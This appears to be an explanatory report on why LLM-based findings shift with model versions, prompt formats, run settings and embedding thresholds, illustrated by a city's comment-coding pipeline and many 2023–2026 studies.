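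The one-fifth cut-off can also hide rapid progress. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic's release page *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, a more than sixteenfold rise in 13 months. But if the finding is "agents fail at freelance projects", the failure rate fell from 97.5 to 58.7 percent, which makes *e* 0.60. On Queen and Zou's scale, the finding would only have weakened, although the 2025 result could no longer help anyone decide whether to try an agent.

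Scores also differed between models at the same date. The same release page lists about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, half the score of Fable 5.2.

### Did GPT-4 get worse in 2023?

Findings can also change while a model's name stays the same. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, July 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. When asked whether a given number was prime, the March version was 97.6 percent accurate and the June version 2.4 percent. Many users had been complaining that GPT-4 was getting worse, and the result seemed to support them.

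Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) replied that they saw evidence of changed behaviour but none of lost capability. All 500 numbers in the test were prime. The March version tended to answer that a number was prime, and the June version that it was not. A program that always outputs "prime" would score 100 percent on such a test, and one that always outputs "not prime" would score zero, though neither can distinguish primes from non-primes. Both would score 50 percent on a test with equal numbers of each.

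Chen and colleagues later ran a balanced test of this kind. GPT-4's accuracy was 84 percent in March and 51 percent in June, a fall of 33 points instead of the earlier 95. If its accuracy on the primes was the same as before, the March version must have been right on about 70 percent of the non-primes, and the June version on almost all of them. In that case, a test using only non-primes would have shown a large improvement from the same update.

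A drop of 33 points is still large, and 51 percent is hardly better than guessing. Chen and colleagues attributed the drop partly to the June version's weaker response to the instruction to think step by step. That fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that users needed slightly different prompts to get the same capability. The balanced test therefore partly supports both sides. GPT-4 had become much worse at this task under this prompt, but the result was weak evidence about what it could do under another.

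The same paper reported that the share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered fell from 52 to 10 percent. This was another case of a formatting error that looked like a wrong answer. The June version had begun to put formatting marks around its code, which help a chat window display the code but prevent it from running.

A change in a model's behaviour can disrupt a running pipeline even if its capability is intact. If an update made the city's LLM wrap each restatement in formatting marks, or ignore the instruction to keep both positions, agreement with the coders would fall immediately. A new prompt or parser can often fix a change in behaviour, but a lost capability requires a different model.

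### Prompts that lose their advantage

The examples so far have mostly been failures that later models overcame. Successes can also fail to carry over, for example when a prompt was tuned for a particular model. A team that tries many wordings and keeps the best one has fitted the prompt to the model as well as to the task.

*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) measured how well prompts optimized for one model work on others, using 400 items from ANLI, a deliberately difficult test of whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers optimized the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before the user's text) for each of several models, then tested each model with the prompts made for the others. Accuracy changed by an average of −1.4 percent from each model's own starting level, and most transfers made no difference or lowered accuracy. A borrowed prompt left about 90 percent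 of a model's answers unchanged. The paper's explanation is that a prompt adapted to one model's failures doesn't generally fix another's.

Transfer can also fail completely. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) cut the worked examples in a prompt to the minimum that each of six models needed, then tested each shortened prompt on the other five. The minimum prompt for Qwen-2.5-32B at a temperature of zero worked on none of them. Results also depended on the receiving model. The larger Qwen-2.5-72B averaged 95.4 percent on those shortened prompts from other models that it could use. Prompts that had been cut further tended to transfer less well, presumably because they relied more on what the original model would fill in.

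*Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which the best prompt templates failed to transfer even between models of one family, and in which models agreed only weakly on which prompts were best. In one of those studies, the agreement was 0.238 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings).

But some prompts do transfer between models. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) searched for ten system prompts that would make a very small model, Qwen3-1.7B, give more varied and original answers. The same prompts improved all six measures of variety and novelty on two models more than fifteen times its size. On one of them, Qwen3-30B-A3B, they beat prompts developed on that model in both quality and novelty. In the other direction, prompts developed on two other models gave Qwen3-1.7B only about two-thirds of the gain in variety that its own prompts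 achieved.

*Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) also had mixed results. Four models improved significantly on chess puzzles with prompts optimized for other models. A prompt optimized for a weaker model raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy from 14.49 to 17.59 percent. Whether a prompt helped depended on the particular pair of models.

These results make sense if a tuned prompt can contain both advice about the task and corrections for one model's recurring faults. Advice about the task, such as what to look for in a chess position, may help any model that didn't already follow it. A correction is useless to a model that doesn't have the fault, and may cause the opposite one. The studies were not designed to separate the two, so this remains a conjecture. If it is right, the line "some comments hold two positions" in the comment pipeline's prompt has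 a good chance of still helping after a change of LLM, while a line in capital letters that somebody added because the old LLM kept writing preambles is less likely to help.

Tuned prompts can also distort a comparison between models. Suppose the city has spent a month tuning the prompt for its present LLM, raising agreement with the coders from 78 to 88 percent. It tries a new LLM with the same prompt and gets 83 percent, so it keeps the old one. But with a plain prompt, the new LLM would have scored 84 percent against the old one's 78, and a week of tuning might have taken it past 88. Because the prompt was tuned only for the old LLM, the city has learned little about which LLM is better for the job.

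### Models that change without notice

The city may not control when its LLM changes. A company that sells access to a model over the internet can change the model's safety filters, default settings or serving software while keeping its name, and can also replace or withdraw the model. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) calls changes under the same name "version drift" and replacement or withdrawal "product drift".

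Facchini tested both with an invented investment fund. An LLM read a start-up's pitch and a profile of its founder, then decided whether to invest and how much. The pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university varied. Facchini ran the audit in September 2025, repeated it a year later and again five weeks after that, making 248,400 calls in all. Founders from elite universities received more money in all 16 test rounds, each covering one model at one date.

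The size of this advantage was less stable. Of the four models audited in 2025, the providers had retired two by the following year, and a third was no longer available through the same route. The fourth was still available under the same name, but its preference for elite universities was only about four-fifths as strong. The successors of the retired models also had the preference, to different degrees, and in one of them it affected whether the model invested rather than how much. The bias towards elite universities found in the 2025 audit therefore persisted in 2026, but none of the audit's figures were still reliable.

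This is good evidence that a silent change can happen, but weak evidence of how often, since only one model could be compared with itself after a year. Providers promised anywhere from no notice to six months' notice, and the provider had missed its own deadline in both cases that Facchini could check.

In *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found*, a developer who writes as NinjaHawk (2026) tested many users' suspicion that companies quietly degrade their models soon after release. The tests ran on Claude Opus 5.5 and began two and a half days after its launch. In four attempts at each of 2,336 questions, the model got about 97 percent of them always right or always wrong, which made them no use for detecting a change. NinjaHawk kept 78 that it sometimes solved and ran them every day with fixed prompts and settings. Accuracy was 58.4 percent in the first ten days, 59.2 percent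 in the next ten and 57.1 percent in the last ten. The standard error on each change was 1.8 points, so neither change is distinguishable from chance.

The test was more sensitive than it appears from those figures. It would probably have detected a fall of 4 points on the panel. Such borderline questions made up only about 3 percent of the original pool, so if the other questions were unaffected, this would be a fall of little more than a tenth of a point across the pool, which an ordinary benchmark would not detect. However, the test covered only a month, whereas Facchini's comparison covered a year. Its questions were also limited to mathematics and other exam-style subjects, so they could not reveal a change in bias or in the format of answers.

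### Retired models and late papers

When a provider retires a model, nobody outside the company can repeat a test that used it. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) counted 8,931 mentions of the 50 most common LLMs in the abstracts of 5,242 biomedical papers that used them. In 42 percent of the mentions, the provider had retired the model by the time of publication or would retire it within two years. Only 2.9 percent of all mentions involved a model that was already retired at publication, so most of the affected papers could be checked when they appeared but not two years later. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, was released in June 2024 and retired in October 2025, and a third of the 172 papers that used it appeared after its retirement.

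The 42 percent figure may well be too low. The calculation treats GPT-4o, which accounts for about 15 percent of the mentions, as safe because OpenAI had not announced a retirement date for it. Wolfrath and colleagues also used a version of GPT-4o to read the abstracts.

A study can lose access to most of its models within months. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that ten of the fifteen models it names were unavailable when its researchers tried to query them on 17 August 2026. One of the ten was Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model that anyone with the right hardware can still run. Open weights allow a test to be repeated years later, but a team that relies on someone else's servers can lose access to an open model as suddenly as to a closed one.

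Even when a model is still available, a newer version has usually been released by the time a paper about it appears. *When Technology Outruns Science* (Gabashvili, 2026) examined 1,845 publications that compared or tested LLMs, and checked whether the newest model in each had a successor in the same line. Among publications from 2026 whose newest model had a known successor, 97 percent came out after that successor. This figure excludes publications whose newest model had no known successor, so the share among all publications from that year would be lower. A larger survey of medical papers by Kim and colleagues, which Gabashvili cites, partly avoids this problem. It found that 94 percent of 5,343 papers had tested models for which a newer release existed, and that the newest model in a typical paper was 14.2 months old.

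Slow peer review is only part of the reason. Of the journal articles that appeared after a successor model and had usable records, 80.6 percent were already out of date in this sense when the journal received them. Preprints, which researchers post online without waiting for review, tested models about 109 days newer than those in journal submissions. Turner concludes that researchers should post their results before sending them to a journal. The age of the tested models varies widely between publications. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026), an audit of 40 publications, includes a preprint on finance exams whose newest model was about 21 days old and another publication whose models were about 639 days old. The second publication appeared 15.6 months after its data were collected.

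A newer release does not invalidate results about the old model, and organizations that still run the old model may need exactly those results. But a paper can mislead when its conclusion is broader than its test. Turner gives the example of an April 2026 article in *PLOS One*, which reported that doctoral students consistently outperform generative AI on fill-in-the-blank and long-answer questions in the life sciences. All the AI answers came from GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The article acknowledges this limitation in its discussion, but a reader who sees only the main claim would take it to be about AI in 2026.

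Readers can correct for a result's dependence on the model and its version only if the paper identifies the model and version used. Some of the publications in the 40-record audit gave no date for their queries, and others named a model family without the exact version. If a vendor has updated a model several times under one name, even someone who can still use the model under that name can't tell whether it is the version originally tested.

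## Dependence on prompt wording and run settings

The same version of a model can give different results when the prompt or run settings change. Some changes that look trivial affect the results, such as writing the same instructions as a list instead of a paragraph.

### One persona in three formats

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, tested how much such choices affect simulations in which LLM agents stand in for people. They began with the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect in each of ten rounds. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 points and the other gets none.

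Every agent's prompt included a persona, a short description of the character to play. The persona was a strategic player who wants the highest long-term payoff and looks for patterns to exploit in the opponent's behaviour. The researchers wrote it as a paragraph, a bullet list and a table. Two copies of a model with the same persona format then played each other, with 30 games per format.

gpt-5.2 agents given the bullet list cooperated 76 percentage points less often than those given the prose. The gap was about 77 points in claude-haiku-4-5, 36 in gemini-2.5-flash and 1 in deepseek-v3.2. Someone who tested gpt-5.2 with only one version would conclude that it is highly cooperative or the opposite, depending on which version they used.

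In October 2026 the same team (Ye, Cao and colleagues) published a follow-up, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, with fuller figures and stricter statistics. It reports that gpt-5.2's cooperation rate was 98.2 percent with the prose format and 23.0 percent with the list format, a gap of 75.2 percentage points. The table gives the change in cooperation, in percentage points, for each pair of formats.

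| Change of format | gpt-5.2 | claude-haiku-4-5 | gemini-2.5-flash | deepseek-v3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose to list | −75.2 | −77.7 | −35.7 | −1.3 |
| Prose to table | −1.2 | −14.3 | −36.0 | −7.7 |
| List to table | +74.0 | +63.3 | −0.3 | −6.3 |

DeepSeek's 1-point gap is only between prose and list. Its cooperation fell by 7.7 points from prose to table, a small but statistically significant drop.

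The three personas also differ slightly in wording. In the prose version, "while staying competitive" is part of the instruction to seek an advantage, whereas the list and the table both have "Stay strategic and competitive" as a separate instruction. The list and the table use the same phrases apart from the table's labels, so comparing those two is a better test of the effect of format. Between them, gpt-5.2's results still differ by 74 points and claude-haiku-4-5's by 63, so wording can't explain most of these models' sensitivity. Gemini behaved almost identically with the list and the table, so its 36-point gap may come from the wording.

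The agents also played against four simple programs, including one that always cooperates and one that copies its opponent's last move. For gpt-5.2, the difference between prose and list averaged 27.1 points against these programs, compared with 75.2 points when two agents played each other. One defection gives the other agent a reason to defect too, so a small initial difference can grow over ten rounds.

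The difference between prose and table shrank instead, from 58.9 points against the programs to 1.2 between agents. Against the program that always cooperates, gpt-5.2 earned 2.00 points more per round with the table than with the prose. That is the largest difference the rules allow, so the table agents must have defected in practically every round and the prose agents in practically none. Yet two table agents cooperated with each other 97 percent of the time. Testing a single agent is therefore a poor guide to how sensitive a group of agents will be to the prompt's format.

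### Changes that did less

The researchers also varied the description of the game while keeping the payoffs the same. Calling the two choices "cooperate fairly" and "exploit" raised gpt-5.2's cooperation by 19.3 points over a neutral description. Since cooperation can't exceed 100 percent, it was at most 80.7 percent under the neutral description. But agents with the same prose persona cooperated 98.2 percent of the time in the persona experiment. This unplanned difference of at least 17 points may be due to wording, since the follow-up includes two differently worded neutral descriptions of the game.

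How the prompt presented the history of earlier rounds mattered much less. The researchers showed it as a table or as sentences, with or without summary statistics. The largest difference in cooperation was 6.2 points in gpt-5.2, 2.7 in claude-haiku-4-5 and 1.0 in deepseek-v3.2. It was 13.8 points in Gemini, but Gemini's games varied so much that this could be chance, so it is unclear whether the format affects Gemini.

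The second simulation was a social network of 100 agents, each with a fixed opinion on whether governments should regulate advanced AI more strictly. Over 15 rounds, agents saw recent posts from their neighbours and could post, repost, reply or stay silent. The main measure was stance assortativity, which is 0 if agents interact with like-minded agents as often as they would by chance, and 1 if they interact only with like-minded agents.

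Some of the changes altered the simulated society itself. When Ye and colleagues connected more like-minded agents at the start, assortativity rose from 0.142 to 0.287 and the share of interactions between like-minded agents rose from 46 to 54 percent. The simulation went from mostly mixed contact to something closer to an echo chamber. When they gave the best-connected positions to agents with different opinions, that share varied between 69 and 76 percent, but assortativity did not change significantly.

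The other changes concerned settings that a researcher might choose without much thought. The follow-up retested them and got different results for gpt-5.2. The table shows the change in assortativity.

| Setting | gpt-5.2, May | gpt-5.2, October | Three other models, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that an agent acts in a round, from 0.3 to 0.5 | Not significant | +0.068 | +0.103 to +0.108 |
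| Rounds of earlier posts that an agent sees, from 2 to 4 | Not significant | −0.009, not significant | +0.063 to +0.092 |
| Number of posts shown, from 5 to 10 | +0.030 | +0.001, not significant | +0.008 to +0.015, significant only in Gemini |

The papers' different statistical tests can't explain the result for the number of posts, because the estimated effect itself fell from 0.030 to almost nothing. The cause is unclear, and until somebody finds it, neither paper's list of harmless settings is a safe guide for another simulation.

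The follow-up also tested persona format in the social network. With gpt-5.2, agents chose the same type of action in 99.7 percent of matched decisions whether their persona was a list or prose. But with prose personas, they directed 5.15 percentage points more of their replies and reposts at agents with different opinions, and assortativity was 0.194 lower. That exceeds the 0.145 difference that the May paper found between the least and most like-minded starting networks, a social condition that a researcher might want to study. Persona format had no significant effect on assortativity in claude-haiku-4-5 or DeepSeek V4 Flash, and a small one (0.035) in Gemini.

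The agents' opinions never changed, so the results are not evidence about persuasion or polarization. The experiments also don't show which format, if any, makes agents behave like people. Ye and colleagues propose an audit card for reporting tests of this kind.

### Moral judgements

Presentation also matters when a single model gives a single answer. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models from 2024 and 2025 judged each post. They could blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or decline to give a verdict. A fifth model wrote eleven altered versions of each post, which were meant to preserve the conflict. Two reviewers checked 100 of them and agreed that all 100 did.

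The researchers first measured how often each model's verdicts differed between runs by giving it the original posts three times at a temperature of 0.4. The rate averaged 8.3 percent, ranging from 3.9 percent for GPT-4.1 to 13.4 percent for DeepSeek V3. An alteration has a detectable effect only if it changes verdicts more often than repetition does.

Small edits, such as adding a remark about the weather, changed 7.5 percent of verdicts, no more than repeating the same prompt did. Adding sentences that made the narrator look better or worse changed 10.8 percent. Rewriting the story in a different narrative voice changed 24.3 percent, and third-person versions had the largest effect. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that such a rewrite can subtly alter how responsible somebody seems, so some of these changed verdicts may be reasonable.

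Changing the instructions also had large effects. On 100 unaltered posts, asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8 percent of verdicts. Moving the same instructions from the user's message to the system prompt changed 22.5 percent of verdicts overall, but 39 percent for GPT-4.1 and 11 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

When given no instructions, the models wrote free-form advice, which another LLM sorted into the five verdicts. Of these verdicts, 55 percent changed. Some of the changes probably came from the sorting, because two people who sorted a sample of the replies agreed on only 66 percent of them.

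The researchers conclude that the instructions matter more than the way the post tells the story. Their comparison exaggerates the difference because they chose the 100 posts to have equal numbers for each of four verdicts. In the full set, more than half of the verdicts blamed the other party, and those verdicts were the most stable. A sample with fewer of them will show more changes whatever the researchers alter. GPT-4.1's 39 percent is still ten times its rate of self-disagreement, and the choice of posts can't easily explain a gap that large.

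### When the configuration changes a study's conclusion

Social scientists often have an LLM label thousands of texts and then test whether two groups of texts differ, for example whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often the choice of model and prompt leads such a study to the wrong conclusion. They call such errors "LLM hacking", even when they are unintentional.

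The team took 37 labelling tasks from 21 published studies and formed 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups. They had 18 models label the texts, with at least five prompts per task and the temperature at zero, which produced 13 million labels. For each hypothesis, they compared the conclusion drawn from the LLM's labels with the one drawn from human labels.

An LLM-based study can find a difference that the human labels don't show, miss one that they do show, or find it in the wrong direction. The overall risk combines these errors:

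risk = (false positive rate + miss rate + wrong-direction rate) / 2

The false positive rate covers hypotheses for which the human labels show no difference, and the other two rates cover those for which the labels show a difference. Dividing by two gives both groups equal weight.

The risk was 31 percent for the most capable models and 50 percent for the smallest. A program that ignored the texts, answered "no difference" half the time and otherwise picked a direction at random would have a risk of (50 + 50 + 25) / 2, or 62.5 percent. The models missed between 31 and 59 percent of real differences, depending on model size. Even when they detected a real difference and got its direction right, their estimates of its magnitude were off by 41 to 77 percent on average.

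A dishonest researcher could do much worse by picking from all the models and prompts in the study. They could produce a false difference for 94.4 percent of the hypotheses where no real difference exists, hide 98.1 percent of the real differences, and reverse the direction of 68.3 percent. These figures are less surprising given that 18 models with five prompts each allow 90 attempts. At the usual 5 percent error rate, 90 independent attempts would produce at least one false positive 99 percent of the time. The attempts here were not independent, but the calculation shows that having many options can by itself make false positives likely. The 31 percent figure is the better guide to honest studies with good models.

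That figure includes cases where a result falls just short of statistical significance with the LLM's labels and just reaches it with the human ones, although the two results hardly differ. Error rates approached 70 percent for hypotheses close to the significance threshold. The human labels are also only a sample, and another sample might have led to a different conclusion. The models included GPT-4o and the Llama 3 family, so the risk with current models may well be lower.

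Prompt wording accounted for less than 1 percent of the explained variation in the risk of wrong conclusions, compared with 21 percent for the task and 8 percent for the model's accuracy in labelling texts. Careful prompt writing therefore offers little protection against wrong conclusions.

Accuracy is not a sufficient safeguard, because the pattern of errors matters as well as their number. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) explains that an LLM's errors can bias a comparison when they are related to the features the study compares, such as which group wrote a text. Suppose the city compares 1,000 comments from shop owners with 1,000 from residents, and 40 percent of each group support the bus lane. One LLM mislabels 10 percent of the opposing comments in both groups as support. Measured support is then 46 percent in each group, which is too high, but the comparison still correctly shows no difference.

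A second LLM mislabels only sarcastic comments. It mislabels 10 percent of the shop owners' opposing comments but only 2 percent of the residents', because the shop owners are more often sarcastic. Its labels put support at 46 percent among shop owners and 41.2 percent among residents, a statistically significant difference even though actual support is the same in both groups. This LLM is still more accurate overall than the first, with 96.4 percent of its labels correct compared with the first LLM's 94 percent.

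Human labels protect better against false positives. Baumann and colleagues found a false positive rate of about 10 percent with 100 human labels alone, compared with 30 to 40 percent when they mixed human and LLM labels without correction. Statistical corrections for the LLM's errors brought false positives down to the accepted level but raised the miss rate by up to 60 percentage points. Small human samples also miss many real differences. Even with 1,000 human labels, the overall risk of error was about 20 percent.

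### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring

Some of the prompt sensitivity that researchers have reported comes from their scoring programs. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates per benchmark. They scored most answers both by fixed rules and with an LLM judge that compared each answer with the correct one. On multiple-choice questions, the rule-based method used the listed option to which the model assigned the highest probability, rather than the model's written answer.

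Rule-based scoring and the LLM judge could give very different results. On the science questions of ARC-Challenge, Gemma 2's accuracy under the rules ranged from 25 to 90 percent depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. Under the LLM judge, the standard deviation was half a percentage point. The ranking of four open-weight models was also more stable under the judge. The average correlation between the rankings from different templates, which is 1 if the order never changes, was 0.92, compared with 0.30 under the rules.

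A rule-based program can work if its rules are good enough. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the program could recognize equivalent expressions, and its results were about as stable as the judge's.

A model's average score can stay stable across prompts even when its answers to individual questions change. For each benchmark, human annotators checked one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. The 12 answers were all correct or all incorrect on only 73 percent of the questions, and on GPQA the figure was 52 percent. A model can answer 80 of 100 questions correctly with each of two prompts and still be right with one prompt and wrong with the other on as many as 40 questions. If the comment pipeline behaves like this, rewording the city's prompt could have little effect on the totals but give its lawyers a different list of objections.

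The rankings on GPQA were also less stable than the paper's main figures suggest. For the four open-weight models, the correlation rose from 0.15 to only 0.50. The paper also reports a correlation of 0.90, but that includes three commercial models, which probably score higher than the open-weight ones whatever the template.

Hua and colleagues' results apply to questions with a correct answer, and they fit the small effect of prompts in the LLM hacking study. They don't explain the Prisoner's Dilemma results, because a program can tell "Cooperate" from "Defect" without subtle judgement. Rigid scoring could still have affected those results, because the program recorded a defection if it couldn't read an answer after one retry. A persona format that led to more unreadable answers would therefore look less cooperative.

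The moral dilemmas had no correct answer either. Training may teach a model to reach the right answer however a question is worded, while nothing similar keeps its preferences stable. That would explain why sensitivity was greatest in the games and the moral dilemmas, but none of these studies tested this explanation.

### The run settings one by one

Researchers often set the temperature to zero, so that the model always chooses the highest-scoring token and results are easier to repeat. But this setting hides how uncertain the model's answer is. If the city's LLM assigns a 55 percent probability to a comment being support and 45 percent to it being opposition, it will report support nearly every time at temperature zero. Thirty runs of a simulation at temperature zero may also be nearly identical, so researchers learn little from them about how much the outcome can vary. A related setting,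 top-p, limits the choice to the most probable tokens. Ye and colleagues set it to 0.95, so the model chose from the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 95 percent.

The seed is the starting number for the random choices. With the same seed, the program should make the same choices again if nothing else changes. Fixing the seed makes a result easier to repeat but no more representative, because it is still only one of many possible results. A team that tries several seeds and reports the best result is selecting a lucky one.

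The token limit sets the maximum length of an answer. Baumann and colleagues allowed 20 tokens, which is enough for a label but would cut off an answer that begins with an explanation. Many services also count a model's hidden reasoning towards the limit, so a model can reach it before producing any visible text. If a model reasons longer about hard questions, a low limit affects those most and can make the model look worse at them than it is. One point in dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking" was whether such a limit explained the failures on long puzzles.

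Reasoning effort determines how much a model works through a problem before it answers. More reasoning often helps with mathematics and programming, but it doesn't necessarily make judgements more stable. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also tested four reasoning models on the moral dilemmas, and the models changed 19.4 percent of their verdicts. QwQ-32B, which checked its own conclusions most often in its written reasoning, was the least stable. This doesn't show that checking causes instability, because models tended to check themselves on the same ambiguous posts. A score at high effort is weak evidence about a pipeline that runs at low effort to save money.

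Tools let a model take actions such as running code or searching the web. A model that might lose count of 5,000 labels can count them exactly by running code. Web search makes a test harder to repeat, because the pages change and may include the test's answers. In the comment pipeline, an LLM that looks up news about the bus lane might also restate the newspaper's account instead of the resident's.

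Numerical precision is the number of digits a computer keeps in its calculations. Companies that run models often store each parameter in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16 to save memory and money. The rounding slightly changes the scores of the candidate tokens. Most answers stay the same, but when two tokens have nearly equal scores, the rounding may change which one the model picks. Copies of a model stored at different precisions are therefore slightly different models, even if they have the same name.

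Providers, the companies that run a model, may offer the same open-weight model with different precision, serving software and default settings. They may also differ in how they combine the system prompt and the user's message into the text the model receives. If the city moves its pipeline to a cheaper provider, it should run the coded comments again, even though the model's name hasn't changed.

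### Why identical calls give different answers

With a temperature of zero and a fixed seed, the same prompt should always produce the same answer. *Ich habe versucht, ein Sprachmodell dazu zu bringen, sich zu wiederholen* (October 2026), a blog post by the German consultancy trendig, describes a simple test of this. The author sent gpt-4.1-mini the same request for three one-sentence reasons 100 times under each of six settings and counted the different answers.

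| Seed | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 100 |
| The same for every call | 30 | 26 |
| Different for every call | 27 | 100 |

At a temperature of 1, fixing the seed reduced the number of different answers from 100 to 26. At a temperature of 0, fixing the seed made no clear difference, as expected when the program makes no random choices. Fixing the seed, setting the temperature to 0, or doing both never brought the number of different answers below 26. These results come from one prompt on one model, so the numbers themselves may not carry over to other cases.

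The remaining variation comes from how computers add numbers. To score each token, the model computes very long sums, and the computer rounds after each step, so the order of the additions affects the result. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if it adds the two 4s first and then adds 8 to 1,000, it rounds 1,008 to 1,010. Real computers keep more digits, so the differences are much smaller but don't disappear.

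The order can change from call to call because of batching. A provider's servers process requests from many customers together, in batches whose size depends on how busy the service is, and the software may divide up the sums differently for different batch sizes. The same prompt can therefore get slightly different token scores at different times. If two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one comes first. Every later token depends on the text so far, so the rest of the answer may then differ too.

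Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab tested this explanation in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). They sent one prompt to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. They then changed the software so that the order of the additions no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 answers were identical. This change requires control of the servers, so customers who only send requests over the internet can't make it themselves.

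Longer answers are more likely to contain a near-tie. Suppose each token has a 0.2 percent chance of differing between two identical runs. A 15-token restatement then has a 3 percent chance of changing, and a 300-token report has a 45 percent chance. At that rate, about 150 of the city's 5,000 restatements would change. Many of the changes would be harmless rewordings, but a few could move a comment to a different policy statement.

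The city should therefore measure this variation before it compares prompts or settings. Suppose three identical runs of the old prompt on the coded comments give 84.6, 85.0 and 86.2 percent agreement, and one run of a new prompt gives 86.0. This result is no evidence that the new prompt is better, because one run of the old prompt scored higher by chance. The city would need to run both prompts several times on the same comments, and count how many matches change as well as how many are correct.

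## Dependence on the embedding method

The city could get a different result from the same restatements by changing how it turns them into embeddings. The formula for cosine similarity, **a**·**b** / (|**a**||**b**|), stays the same, but the lists of numbers that go into it and the meaning of the result depend on the embedding method.

### What an embedding method includes

| Choice | How it can change the result |
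|---|---|
| Embedding model | It determines which texts lie close together and what range the scores fall in |
| Splitting of text | One embedding for a ten-page letter blends all its topics, while one per paragraph can match several policy statements |
| Instruction prefix | Some models expect a few words before the text, such as "query:", and give a different embedding without them |
| Number of dimensions | Some models let users keep only the first few hundred numbers of each list, which saves storage but loses detail |
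| Similarity measure | Cosine ignores the lengths of the lists, while the dot product (the top of the fraction) does not, so the two can rank texts differently |
| Threshold | It sets the score at which two texts count as a match |

A reported similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret without all six.

### A threshold that fits only one model

Suppose embedding model A scores true matches near 0.86 and non-matches near 0.70, while model B scores them near 0.62 and 0.10. If the pipeline counts any score of 0.80 or above as a match, it passes validation with A but fails with B, because hardly any pair reaches 0.80 under B. Yet the gap between matches and non-matches is 0.52 under B and only 0.16 under A.

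A wide gap helps only if the scores don't vary too much within each group. Suppose each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05 under A and 0.08 under B.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True matches missed at 0.80 | 11.5% | 98.8% |
| Non-matches accepted at 0.80 | 2.3% | Almost none |
| Threshold halfway between the groups | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| Errors in each group at that threshold | 5.5% | 0.06% |

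The failure under B comes from the scoring step, so it is not evidence against the LLM's restatements or B's embeddings. With a threshold of 0.36, B would perform much better than A. The city can detect this kind of failure by looking at the scores of both groups, or by counting how often a true match scores higher than a non-match, which requires no threshold. The true match scores higher 98.8 percent of the time under A and over 99.99 percent of the time under B. If the groups separate well, the city should set a new threshold using some of the coded comments and measure agreement on the others.

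The city's actual threshold of 0.6 would suit neither model. With model A, about 98 percent of non-matches would reach it, so a comment that fits none of the forty statements would almost certainly be matched to one anyway. With model B, the pipeline would discard 40 percent of the true matches.

Some embedding models place nearly all texts in a narrow range of directions, a property called anisotropy, so even unrelated texts get high cosine similarity scores. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) offers a simple check of whether cosine similarity is reliable for a given model.

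*A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs* (Marín, 2026) compared right and wrong answers to the same questions under four embedding models. One set had 500 questions from HaluEval, a benchmark whose wrong answers come from an LLM. For the other set, a non-expert made up answers to 212 questions from memory. The table shows the average similarity between the right and wrong answers, and how often the right answer was closer to the question than the wrong one, which would be 50 percent by guessing.

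| Embedding model | HaluEval: similarity | HaluEval: right answer closer | Human-written: similarity | Human-written: right answer closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.10 | 97.2% | 0.77 | 78.3% |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.11 | 95.4% | 0.72 | 69.3% |
| bge-small-en-v1.5 | 0.45 | 96.6% | 0.85 | 71.7% |
| gte-small | 0.78 | 88.4% | 0.92 | 69.3% |

The same HaluEval answers have an average similarity of 0.10 under one embedding model and 0.78 under another, so no single threshold could suit both. Choosing the closer answer worked fairly well under all four models because it only compares scores from the same model. In the comment pipeline, picking the highest-scoring statement should therefore be less sensitive to a change of embedding model than the 0.6 threshold is.

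### Opposites that lie close together

Even a well-chosen threshold is useful only if the similarity scores reflect meaning. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) proved in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* that cosine similarities can be arbitrary in some simple linear models. Models of this kind are used to recommend films, and they predict a user's interest in a film from the dot product of the embeddings of the user and the film.

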